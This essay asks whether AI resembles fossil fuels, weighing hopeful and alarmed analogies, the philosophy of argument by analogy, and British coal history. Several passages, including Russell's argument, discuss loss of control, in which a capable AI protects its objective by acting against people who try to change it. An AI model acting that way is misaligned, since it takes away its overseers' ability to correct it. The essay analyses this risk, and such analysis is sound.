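# Is AI like fossil fuels? What past technological revolutions show about AI's long-run benefits and risks

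## What is claimed when AI is compared to fossil fuels

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which until recently needed a human mind, such as writing, translating, programming and planning. Nobody knows yet how far it will change society, and people who try to guess usually compare it to an older technology whose effects are familiar, such as steam power, electricity, the atomic bomb or fossil fuels. Fossil fuels (coal, oil and gas) powered the Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand work to machine work that began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and they still supply most of the world's energy. They made whole countries rich, but burning them also polluted the air and released the carbon dioxide that is now warming the planet. People who expect great good from AI and people who expect great harm can therefore both cite fossil fuels.

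### Machine labour and mental labour

Alex Epstein states the hopeful version most directly. He is an American writer who has defended fossil fuels for over a decade, and his Center for Industrial Progress is a for-profit think tank. In April 2026 he gave his first speech on AI at his own annual energy conference. In his summary of the speech, *Why I think AI will be a new fundamental of human flourishing*, he predicts that AI can do as much for people as cheap energy has done.

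Epstein considers something cheap when people give up few hours of their lives to get it. He argues that cheap energy saves hours because machines do the work ("machine labor", in his term). One person in a combine harvester reaps and threshes as much wheat as roughly 1,000 people once did by hand. Machines also do things that no number of people could do, such as keeping a premature baby alive in an incubator. At a US House Oversight Committee roundtable in July, he said that the average American has the equivalent of 75 machine servants working around the clock (Epstein 2026, *Why China is outcompeting America*).

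He then drew the parallel with AI, telling the committee that Americans are rich in physical work but poor in mental work. Wealthy families buy mental work from private tutors, on-call doctors and personal assistants, and he said AI will make something similar available to everybody at a small fraction of the price. Beyond the analogy, he argued that because people's minds produced the combustion engine and the better battery, a technology that multiplies mental work should multiply physical abundance as well.

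Epstein attaches three conditions. People have to value AI properly, which for him means recognising how much good it can do. They have to learn what it does badly and check what it produces, because it has no independent contact with reality. Governments have to "liberate" it, mainly by letting companies build data centres and power plants without years of permitting.

Epstein also complains that critics list AI's harms and leave out its benefits, just as opponents of fossil fuels did. He has long made this charge. Econlib (2014), in an admiring review of his book *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, quotes him on experts who "almost always focus on the risks of a technology but never the benefits". He calls one version of the error the "abuse-use fallacy", the argument that because people can abuse AI, nobody should use it. He also refuses to defend AI as a necessary evil, because he thinks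 defenders of fossil fuels conceded too much when they argued that way.

Rejecting a technology only because it can be abused is a fallacy, since the same reasoning would rule out kitchen knives. But a critic who expects AI's abuse to be frequent and terrible enough to outweigh its benefits has done the weighing that Epstein asks for and reached a different answer. Some of the fear has nothing to do with abuse. Many AI researchers worry about loss of control, in which a capable system pursues something its makers never intended and they cannot stop it. In July Epstein told the committee that people can deal with most of AI's hazards "fairly straightforwardly", and he discussed electricity prices, water, noise and jobs. His answers there are often sensible (a data centre short of water can cool itself with more electricity). But he left out loss of control, which the critics consider the largest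 harm.

### Size, verdict and policy

Epstein's comparison combines three claims: AI will change life about as much as fossil fuels did, the gains will outweigh the harms, and governments should not interfere. People who hear the comparison tend to accept or reject all three together, though each can be true while the others are false.

Someone could accept the comparison's claim about the size of AI's effects and still doubt its verdict on them. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks what would follow if AI could do any task that people do. One modest use would be to raise everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country. That would lift the world's output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Russell puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion (about $674 trillion a year for ever, divided by a discount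 rate of 5 per cent). The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed railways, electricity, oil and computers. A system that could produce such a rise would be transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

In the same essay, Russell argues that the way engineers now build AI would make disaster almost inevitable at that level of ability. He says that engineers give a machine a fixed objective, but people cannot write down everything they care about, and a sufficiently able machine will protect its objective, including by acting against people who want to change it. The $13.5 quadrillion figure does not show whether that will happen.

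Judging whether AI's large effects would be good on balance requires some way of adding up good and bad outcomes. The usual method is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and sums the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 90 per cent chance of making everyone ten times richer and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Counted in income alone, the expected result is nine times what people have today (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0). Many people would still reject that gamble because they consider extinction worse than a year without income. The judgment therefore depends on the probabilities and on how much one subtracts for the worst outcome, which the size of the potential benefit does not determine.

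Someone can also think AI will be good on balance without expecting its effects to be as large as those of fossil fuels. Amar Bhidé argues in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* that AI resembles telephony or vaccines, which became very useful as many people slowly improved them, and that people who talk of existential danger mistake a mania for progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", hold a related view.

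Policy depends even less on whether a technology does more good than harm. Epstein gives a second reason for freeing AI, which is that a country that falls behind becomes insecure in a hostile world. A government could act on that reason even if it wished nobody had invented AI. Conversely, a technology may do far more good than harm and still need regulation because of an externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The driver who buys petrol and the company that sells it both gain, and neither pays for the warming, so drivers will burn too much even if petrol does more good than harm overall. A carbon tax is the textbook response, and it leaves petrol on sale. The claim that governments were right to leave fossil fuels alone therefore needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that fossil fuels were worth it.

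### Fossil fuels as a warning

Writers who fear AI tell the same history in a different order. In their version, the gains from fossil fuels came first and were obvious, while the harm built up unseen across the globe. By the time governments took the harm seriously, the economy depended on fossil fuels. The Financial Times' *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* starts this history in 1856, when the American scientist Eunice Newton Foote showed that carbon dioxide could warm the planet. According to the column, cigarettes and social media followed the same course, and AI will too. This is a forecast about governments. It assumes no particular catastrophe and would hold even if AI turned out fairly harmless.

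*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, written for Resources by an energy policy researcher, makes a stronger version of the comparison, calling AI "climate change on steroids". The argument borrows from the economist Martin Weitzman, who wrote in 2014 that deep uncertainty about warming is a reason for strong policy because nobody can rule out the worst outcomes. On this view, AI poses the same kind of risk, one that is global, perhaps small, and impossible to undo. The main difference is that the worst of climate change is decades or centuries away, while some experts put the worst of AI within several years.

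The author admits not knowing how likely any of this is, and also grants that AI's benefits could be "massive". These positions are consistent, and they show again that the policy claim depends little on the verdict. The claim does depend on how small the chance of catastrophe can get before it stops mattering, and on what the guardrails would cost, but the article leaves both questions open. The article also counts both mass unemployment and human extinction as catastrophes. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that kills a large share of humanity or disables civilisation. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Mass unemployment would be dreadful, but it does not meet either definition.

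Two works on AI risk use climate change more sparingly, as evidence of how people respond to warnings of danger. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) observes that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront warming, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a world in which most people know that nobody can reliably control advanced systems. Some developers might still press on, because they think the danger is smaller than others do or because they will accept more risk for profit or advantage. Climate change seems to be a precedent for this. The same work notes that the precedent may not hold, because AI's harms could arrive sooner, be more direct and be easier to attribute, all of which would probably make governments react faster than they did to carbon dioxide.

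Writers disagree even about how bad the climate precedent is. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) treats climate change as the danger that the world handled comparatively well, with the Paris Agreement, an international scientific panel and hundreds of billions of dollars. He writes that none of this is enough, but he sees nothing on that scale for AI.

Russell has also used the industry to illustrate the control problem. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he told the NZ Herald. In his account, people gave the industry one fixed objective, profit, and it pursued that objective so well that it outwitted the rest of humanity. This is a metaphor, since the companies are made up of people, but it links the externality to the fear about machines because both problems come from what the objective leaves out.

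In June 2026, The New Republic compared AI companies with oil companies. Its climate reporter wrote that the safety proposals of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI resembled the conduct of oil producers who endorsed a global climate agreement but kept lobbying against rules they disliked. She also noted that the world does not depend on language models, the text-producing systems these companies sell, as it does on oil. Economies would break down within months without oil, whereas nearly everyone can remember life before chatbots. This difference matters for Epstein's argument, which starts from the fact that modern life depends on fossil fuels. Such dependence on AI is still only a prediction, which weakens his evidence for the verdict and means that regulating AI now would cause less disruption than regulating it later.

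### The green transition, electricity and the bomb

In an essay published by Project Syndicate in June 2026, the economists Bauer and Wagner compare AI to the green transition, the move from fossil fuels to solar power, wind and electric vehicles. Both need trillions of dollars up front and pay off later. Both may also raise prices for a while. Bauer and Wagner cite a BlackRock Investment Institute estimate that building out AI could add up to half a percentage point to inflation over ten years before productivity gains bring it down. Both put people out of work, though in different jobs. Bauer and Wagner report that relative employment in early-career posts in fields such as customer service and software development has already fallen by 16 per cent in three years, while the green transition will hit workers in the fossil fuel industry hardest. A different superpower leads each transition,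 the United States in chip design and China in clean energy.

Bauer and Wagner advise guiding both changes rather than blocking either, through retraining, a share of the benefits for local communities, and faster permits once those are in place. They and Epstein want much the same thing on permits, despite their opposite views of fossil fuels. But Bauer and Wagner call the long-run gains of AI clear and both changes all but inevitable, and they do not discuss catastrophic risk. Their comparison is useful for managing the transition, but it offers no argument that the outcome will be good.

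AI is more often compared to electricity than to fossil fuels. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech at Stanford. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that a search for the phrase in January 2020 returned about 37,000 hits. People who use it usually mean that AI will spread into every industry over decades and do most of its good outside the AI industry.

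The nuclear comparison draws attention to danger and to rivalry between states. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell fears a race as dangerous as the Cold War, in which governments let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) suggests that the United States and China negotiate an AI disarmament treaty. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, would compare AI's risks to those of the bomb and its economics to those of the Industrial Revolution, but warns that a bomb needs rare materials and large plants, while anyone can copy an AI model once its files are public. Ding and Dafoe object to the nuclear comparison because nuclear weapons are a narrow technology and they think AI belongs in a different class.

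### The fuel and the engine

That class is general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, improve over time and prompt further inventions. Economists' definitions largely go back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Ding and Dafoe draw on that paper and on later work by Richard Lipsey and others to set out three properties.

- **Pervasiveness.** The technology has many different uses and many industries use it. A screw meets only half of this, since almost every industry uses screws and all of them use screws to fasten things.
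- **Scope for improvement.** Engineers can go on making it better for a long time.
- **Complementarities.** Most of the benefit arrives when other technologies and ways of working change to suit it. Factory owners who simply swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had a motor of its own.

Fossil fuels easily pass the test of pervasiveness, since they heat houses, drive ships, generate electricity and go into plastics. They do badly on improvement. A tonne of coal of a given grade holds as much energy now as it did in 1800. Mining got better, and the engines that burned the coal improved far more. The complementary inventions were also built around the engine. Strictly speaking, then, the technology is the steam engine, and fuel is an input to it. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) gives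 the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet as examples, but no fuels. Epstein's own best example is also a machine, the combine harvester.

AI fits the definition better than coal does. Programmers, call centres, analysts and schools already use it. Its developers have predicted fairly accurately how much a model improves with more training data and computing power, so AI appears to have room to improve. The third property is harder to judge early because it depends on how firms reorganise. Ding and Dafoe said only that AI was "plausibly" a general-purpose technology as important as electricity. Even if AI clearly had all three properties, that would support only the claim about size, because they describe how far a technology reaches and how it grows. A technology with all three could still do more harm than good.

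If AI is the engine, its fuel is the electricity and chips it runs on. Carbon dioxide comes from the fuel, so a factory can keep its motors and switch to wind power. The green transition depends on this kind of substitution, which people hope will let them keep the benefits of their machines. Cleaner power stations would likewise cut the emissions from data centres, but they would not reduce the dangers that worry Russell, which come from AI's ability to plan and act, the same ability people are paying for. Makrehchi gives the example of drug design, where the model that helps a chemist find a medicine may help somebody else make a new pathogen.

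## What an argument from analogy can show

Unlike coal's, AI's main dangers come from the same ability that people pay for. Any two things differ in some way, so this difference weakens Epstein's comparison only if his conclusion depends on it. Philosophers have long sought a mechanical rule for deciding which differences matter. They haven't found one, but they have worked out where to look for the differences that do.

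### Mountains on the Moon

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. Someone knows a good deal about one case, the source, and less about another, the target. The two are alike in some ways, and the source has a further feature, so the person concludes that the target probably has it too. Philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers whatever people know about the source but have not yet checked in the target, and it always includes the feature being projected onto the target.

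John Norton discusses an example from Galileo in *The Material Theory of Induction*. In a 1610 book, Galileo described watching through his telescope as the boundary between light and dark moved across the waxing Moon. Bright points appeared on the dark side, ahead of the boundary, then grew and joined the lit part. The same thing happens on Earth at dawn, when the sun lights the mountain tops while the plains are still in shadow. In this analogy, the Earth is the source, the Moon is the target, the moving pattern of light is the known similarity, and mountains are the projected feature. Galileo also suspected a difference, a layer of dense vapour around the Moon. He had to assume that this layer did not bend the light enough to create false peaks.

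Galileo could even work out how tall the Moon's mountains were. Some peaks lit up at a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the boundary between light and dark, which is a tenth of its radius R. The ray that reaches such a peak grazes the surface at the boundary, so the peak, the grazing point and the Moon's centre form a right-angled triangle. The peak is therefore √(R² + (R/10)²) from the centre, or about 1.005R, and rises about R/200 above the surface. With a radius of roughly 1,080 miles, that comes to a little over five miles, compared with Galileo's answer of four.

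The Moon also has broad dark depressions that look like seas, but they hold no water. The Earth and the Moon were just as similar in this case as in the case of the mountains, so their overall resemblance cannot explain why one inference succeeded and the other failed. Norton attributes the success to the fact that any uneven body lit from one side shows this pattern of light and shadow as it turns. Galileo could have used a person's head turning beside a lantern instead of the Earth. Dark depressions, however, do not reliably contain water.

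Adding up similarities is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy, though the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought each one helped a little unless people knew it was irrelevant. Some similarities even count against the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it is freezing. But cold is bad for life, so the analogy is better evidence for life on ancient Mars, which was warmer. AI and fossil fuels may share a feature of this sort. Both offer the prospect of large early profits, which gives companies a reason to resist rules.

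### Which similarities count

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in 1966. She required that the shared features be causally tied to the feature the argument projects onto the target, and that no essential property or cause in the source be known to be missing from the target. She gave the analogy between heat and a fluid as an example of failure. Physicists had used it to build a successful theory of heat conduction, since heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as water runs downhill. But fluids are conserved, and in the nineteenth century physicists found that heat is not, because it can turn into work and back. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so Hesse considered the analogy no longer acceptable.

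Her conditions rule out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity made in laboratories, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve shared properties to this one.

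The philosopher Paul Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, therefore sets two looser conditions. The source case must contain a clear relationship, and it must be possible to generalise that relationship.

- **Prior association.** In the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the projected feature. The connection can be causal, but it can also be statistical or a matter of mathematical proof.
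- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be no known reason why that connection would fail in the target. A difference is critical if the connection in the source depended on the thing that is missing.

An arguer only has to show that nothing known breaks the connection in the target, not prove that the connection holds there. This low standard suits a modest conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "plausible" can mean that a claim has some particular probability, or only that it deserves investigation. Many analogies in science are meant to show only that a claim deserves investigation. Darwin told a friend in 1860 that the analogy with animal breeding, together with what people knew about variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He proposed testing it by whether it explained a large number of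 facts, and he thought that it did. Epstein's conclusion is much stronger, since he wants governments to act on it.

Norton thinks that even Bartha's conditions are too general. In his view, no formal pattern separates good analogies from bad ones, and each good one rests on a particular fact that covers both cases. Engineers, for example, draw an analogy between the friction on a fluid flowing through a pipe and the heat it passes to the walls. If the analogy is good, the friction factor divided by eight should equal the Stanton number, a measure of heat transfer. Engineers tested this by measurement rather than by weighing similarities against differences, and found that the two numbers roughly match for gases in turbulent flow but not for liquids or for smooth flow.

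Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal pattern, but objects that the fact covering both cases is often what people are trying to establish, so they cannot start from it. The hopeful argument about AI, for example, needs a fact like "technologies that multiply human abilities leave people better off", and people dispute whether that covers AI. Norton's advice is still useful here, because someone who doubts the analogy will learn more by studying AI than by refining the comparison.

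### The argument for AI, premise by premise

Written out in full, the hopeful argument looks like this.

1. Fossil fuels greatly multiplied the physical work that each person could command.
2. They did serious harm and still left most people far better off.
3. AI will greatly multiply the mental work that each person can command.
4. Whatever kept the harms of fossil fuels smaller than the gains will also hold for AI.
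5. So AI will probably do serious harm and still leave most people far better off.

People who make the comparison usually state the other premises and leave out the fourth. Without it, the argument supports only the conclusion that the gains will be large. Epstein gives a plausible causal explanation for those gains, since more work done per hour means more goods and more free time, and there is no obvious reason why mental work would not have the same effect. But the verdict on fossil fuels also depended on the size of the harms, and we can infer little about that from the amount of work machines do. The fourth premise needs a list of what kept the harms down.

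| What helped make fossil fuels worth having | Status for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They multiplied useful work | Shared | AI already writes, translates and programs for people, though nobody knows how large the gain will become |
| The fuel had no aims and could not act | Absent | AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, choose their own steps |
| People directed the energy | Unknown | People direct AI by instructing and training it, and experts dispute whether this will work for much more capable systems |
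| Harms grew slowly enough for people to notice | Unknown | Job losses and power shortages would probably give warning, but a new pathogen or a loss of control might not |
| Societies survived to correct the harms | Unknown | Nobody can observe this in advance |

The second row shows the known difference that matters most. People seem to have been able to direct the energy in coal partly because coal is passive. A boiler might explode, but it would not try to get around its safety valve. If so, the difference is critical in Bartha's sense. People may still keep control of AI by other means, such as better training or close monitoring, but the history of coal is no evidence that they will. Reports of what AI systems have done are a better guide.

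Even the history of fossil fuels, the source of the analogy, is less settled than the argument requires. Many countries have cut city smoke, which was easy to see, but the world has not yet corrected the harm from carbon dioxide, which is invisible. Someone who thinks warming will turn out very badly may not accept the second premise.

A defender of the argument could object that this test is unfair, because nobody in 1800 knew whether societies would survive coal either, and waiting to find out would have meant giving up the Industrial Revolution. The objection is right that ignorance about the future is no evidence against AI, since it would rule out every new technology. But people in 1800 had no particular reason to expect that coal would pursue ends of its own, whereas researchers such as Russell have described in some detail how AI might. Their reasons may be wrong, but we have to examine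 them to find out, and the example of coal does not help with that.

The alarmed version of the analogy is that governments responded late to fossil fuels, AI is similar, and so governments will respond late to AI. It is fairly clear that the response to fossil fuels was late because the harm was delayed and fell on others, so few of those involved had a reason to stop early. The harm from AI companies' mistakes can also fall on others instead of the companies, so part of this explanation carries over, but the long delay may not. The analogy also gives almost no support to the claim that AI could kill everyone, because fossil fuels never posed a comparable threat, so that claim needs arguments about AI itself.

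### Which past cases to count

A single past case is easy to cherry-pick. It looks fairer to assign AI to a group of past cases, called a reference class, and use how often things went well in that group as a base rate, but the base rate depends on the group chosen. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* explains that any event can belong to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. He argues that this problem affects every major account of what probability is, including those that treat it as a degree of belief.

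*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of meeting a bear. The bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are dangerous.

AI has the same trouble. If it belongs with all technologies, it will probably turn out well, since most inventions have done more good than harm. If it belongs with general-purpose technologies, we should expect very large gains that take decades to arrive and a good deal of upheaval on the way. Weapons suggest a race between rival states, and treaties if things go well. The fourth candidate is a new intelligent species. The nearest precedent there is our own, and the spread of human beings went badly for many other animals. (That comparison has gaps too, because other animals did not design or train us.)

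The historical record may show how often the members of a class turned out well, but it cannot show which of these classes to use for AI. Statisticians often prefer the narrowest class that still has enough cases. That works when one class is part of another, as general-purpose technologies are part of technologies, but "weapon" and "general-purpose technology" only overlap, and "new intelligent species" has hardly any members. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer with a million drivers, for example, can check whether its groupings predict accidents. The paper concedes that these methods cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and AI's arrival is an individual case.

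Holly Elmore (2023), in *The “technology” bucket error*, argues against using the broadest class, "technology". A bucket error means treating separate things as one. The standard example is a girl who cries over a misspelled word because she thinks being a writer and being able to spell are the same. Elmore says people make this mistake with "technology", which covers ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses. People who call technology good also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without holding the world back. She thinks AI could just as accurately be called a weapon or, later, an "alien mind", and that we should reason about what it could do instead of about the word.

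Replying under Elmore's post, Matthew Barnett mostly agreed but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb. He compared it to "lying is bad", which has exceptions but is worth following until someone shows that a particular case is an exception. He had not seen a good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe by default. Julian Hazell replied that someone might think AI fits the general rule, because a wonderful outcome is 90 per cent likely, and still find a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe far too high. Barnett then said that he also thought the existential risk was much too high.

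Another commenter defended using the broad class, all technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can, did not exist, so the commenter argued that nobody could test which class it belonged to. The commenter concluded that the only rational choice was the class with the most examples, and that this class has a positive expected value.

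The reply has some force, because a forecaster who is free to pick a tiny class can reach any conclusion, and a large class at least limits that freedom. But extra cases help only if they resemble the new one in the ways that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have made 1,000 inventions. Ten of them could kill on a large scale, and only five, all among those ten, did more harm than good. The base rate of net-harmful inventions is then 0.5 per cent in the broad class and 50 per cent among the ten. If people invented another 1,000 harmless things, such as new hair clips, the broad rate would halve, but we would have learned nothing about AI.

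The same commenter offered an analogy with bone marrow transplants, some of which kill as many as 66 per cent of patients. Patients accept that risk because they would certainly die without treatment. That reason does not carry over to AI, as Bartha's conditions require, because humanity does not face certain death if it builds AI more slowly or not at all. A patient who expected to live another forty years without the transplant would refuse it. It is also no longer true that there is nothing to test. Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, but researchers can examine systems far more capable than those of 2023.

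### Fifty-five metaphors

People have compared AI to dozens of things besides fossil fuels. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. His list includes a brain, an alien, a slave, a mirror, a toxin and "the new electricity / fire / internal combustion engine". It doesn't include fossil fuels, but Maas does discuss the habit of calling data oil. The comparison makes data look like a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and draws attention away from where the data came from. *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes several newer lists, including a very detailed taxonomy that Michelangelo Conoscenti based on conversations with language models.

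Maas also recorded what policymakers tend to notice under each description. People who call AI the new electricity tend to discuss how widely industries will use it and who will share in the gains. People who compare it to nuclear weapons discuss rival states and the spread of dangerous systems. The choice of analogy can also matter in court. If a US judge treats a chatbot as a kind of search engine, a 1996 law may protect the company from liability for what the chatbot writes, but the company may be liable if the judge decides that the chatbot creates its own content.

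It is less clear how much these descriptions change people's minds. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast recommended law and order, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to policies like those used in public health. Most of the second group still favored law and order, but by a smaller majority. An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation gives a higher-stakes case, the 1965 argument within Lyndon Johnson's administration over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea.

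Using several analogies together helps because each leaves out something different. Electricity spread through every industry, as AI may, but it required new wires to every building, while AI travels over the existing internet. Electricity also has no goals. Climate change resembles AI in that each country gains if others hold back and it does not, but climate scientists largely agree about the cause, while AI researchers still disagree about how large the danger is. Some people compare AI systems that help build better AI systems to a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists could calculate whether a chain reaction would sustain itself, but nobody can yet do that reliably for AI.

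*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) cautions against trusting articles that claim AI is nothing new because it is just like something else, and says we understand AI too poorly to draw confident analogies. The essay also recalls that electronic computers eliminated the jobs of people who did calculations by hand, who were themselves called computers. Those losses were a tiny part of the machines' effect on work, so a forecaster who focused on them would have been right about those jobs but missed nearly all the other changes.

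### What analogies do well

Kenny Easwaran notes in his review of *By Parallel Reasoning* that arguments by analogy are weaker than statistical or deductive ones, and that people typically use them when they don't yet know enough for anything stronger. Used that way, analogies are good for suggesting what to check. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new compounds as treatments for spasms when he noticed that one of them, now called meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine was known to do that. He guessed from this similarity that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it.

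Fossil fuels suggest tests of this kind for AI. Researchers can directly study who bears the losses when an AI system causes harm, how hard it would be for a hospital or a bank to stop using it after ten years, and how long firms take to reorganise around it. The answers would be useful even if AI resembled coal in no other way.

Past cases can also refute a claim that something never happens, because one exception is enough. If fossil fuels left people better off overall, then a technology that does grave harm can still be worth having, and critics of AI who assume otherwise will have to explain why AI's harms would be worse. Carbon dioxide refutes the opposite claim, that a product that benefits its buyers never seriously harms anyone else. Elmore's examples of restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons are a fair answer to people who insist that nobody can ever hold back a powerful technology,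 but they don't settle how well those restrictions worked or whether similar ones would work for software that people can copy.

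## Economic history: what fossil fuels gave and what they cost

The hopeful argument about AI assumes that fossil fuels left most people far better off despite the harm they did. We can check much of this because economic historians have reconstructed wages, coal prices and death rates for Britain, the first country to industrialise. Living standards there clearly rose enormously over two centuries. It is less clear how much of the rise came from coal, and the first two generations of industrial workers saw little improvement.

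### Before and after coal

Before people burned coal on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from plants. Wood heated houses and smelted iron, grass fed the horses, and grain fed the people. The historian E. A. Wrigley calls this an organic economy, and it was limited by land. Making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland.

Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, collect several historians' attempts to measure how far coal lifted that limit. By Wrigley's count, the coal that England mined in 1800 gave as much heat as 11 million acres of woodland, in a country of 32 million acres. David Landes worked out that the coal the United Kingdom burned in 1870 held enough energy to feed 850 million men. The country had about 31 million inhabitants, so each of them had the food energy of some 27 men, a calculation much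 like Epstein's 75 machine servants. (Steam engines wasted most of the heat in their coal, but people waste most of what they eat, too.)

Engine power is a more direct measure. Britain had about 170,000 horsepower installed in 1800 and 9.8 million in 1907. Installed power per thousand people rose from about 16 horsepower to about 250.

Incomes rose more slowly than power did. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses the standard estimates of British output, which show output per worker growing by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 and by another 90 per cent between 1840 and 1900. The average worker of 1900 was therefore nearly 2.8 times as productive as the worker of 1780. Most of the growth in incomes came after 1900, in Britain and everywhere else. Life expectancy followed a similar course, rising from about 41 years for a baby born in England around 1841 to about 81 for one born there now.

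Fossil fuels explain only part of this progress, because vaccines, sewers and antibiotics saved many of those lives. Cheap energy helped pay for the sewers and pump the water, but a country could have vaccinated its people without coal. Britain began vaccinating when most of its machinery still ran on water power.

### How much of it was coal?

Wrigley thinks Britain could not have industrialised without coal, though he doesn't think coal was enough on its own. Fernihough and O'Rourke summarise another work by Allen, in which he argues that British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so inventors could profit from designing machines that burned coal and saved labour. Where coal cost more and workers cost less, the early machines lost money, and they spread only as engineers made them more efficient.

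Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's importance with data on 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They had no figures for income that far back, so they used population as a sign of economic activity. They measured how far each city was from the nearest of 124 major coalfields and asked whether being close to coal began to matter once people had the new machines. In simplified form, their equation is:

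ln(population) = city effect + year effect + β × ln(proximity to coal) × (1 after 1750, 0 before)

The city effect allows for places like London that were always large, and the year effect allows for the general growth of cities. β measures the extra growth of cities near coal after 1750. The full version also allows for rivers, coasts, national borders and how well potatoes grow nearby, because other economists had linked potatoes to the growth of cities.

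People may have opened coalfields near cities that were already big enough to buy the coal. To avoid confusing cause and effect, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and formed long before the cities existed. Closeness to coal made no difference to a city's size before 1750 but made a large difference afterwards, first in Britain and later on the Continent. When they removed the effect of coal from each city's population in 1900, about 60 per cent of Europe's urban growth since 1750 disappeared.

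I would trust the pattern more than the 60 per cent figure. If coal drew people away from other cities, towns near the coalfields would grow, but Europe as a whole might gain little. The percentage also depends on a choice of units. Fernihough and O'Rourke define proximity as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, so the coal effect is zero only for a city 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield. In effect, they compare the real Europe with one in which every city is that far from coal. Using 1,000 instead would leave β unchanged, because the year effect absorbs the difference, but it would reduce the share explained. The abstract of the 2021 published version reports faster growth near coalfields but gives no percentage.

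Gregory Clark and David Jacks (2004) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*. They start with the rents that landowners charged for the right to mine. If the easy coal had been running out in the 1740s, its owners would have expected prices to rise and would have left it in the ground unless someone paid them high rents to mine it at once. When Clark and Jacks simulated such a market, rents came to about 42 per cent of the price of coal at the pit. In more than 200 actual leases from north-east England, they averaged about 10 per cent.

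Some colliery owners even paid others not to dig. One group spent £300 a year for 42 years to keep a pit near the Tyne closed, hoping to keep prices up. They would hardly have needed to pay if the landowner stood to profit by waiting. Clark and Jacks conclude that miners could have dug much more coal at about the same cost well before 1760 if enough people had wanted it. Productivity in coal mining rose by only about 0.1 per cent a year, compared with 3.1 per cent in cotton textiles.

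They then imagine England without its coal. If the same coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands, shipping it to England would have cost about 3.9 per cent of GDP. If Europe had had no usable coal at all, English households would have burned wood from the Baltic, roughly doubling their fuel bills at a cost of about 2 per cent of GDP in the 1860s. Industry would have lost at least another 4 per cent. Fernihough and O'Rourke, citing the 2007 version, give the total as no more than 4 per cent. On any of these estimates, England would have been somewhat poorer but would still have industrialised. Tepper and Borowiecki, who modelled how fast Britain's population could grow without outrunning its food, also gave coal a minor role, behind better technology and the movement of work out of farming.

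These two camps are partly answering different questions. Wrigley asks how much energy coal supplied. Clark and Jacks ask how much worse off people would have been with the next best fuel, which is closer to what we mean by a benefit. Similarly, if a passenger could have made a journey by bus, the benefit of the train is only its advantage over the bus.

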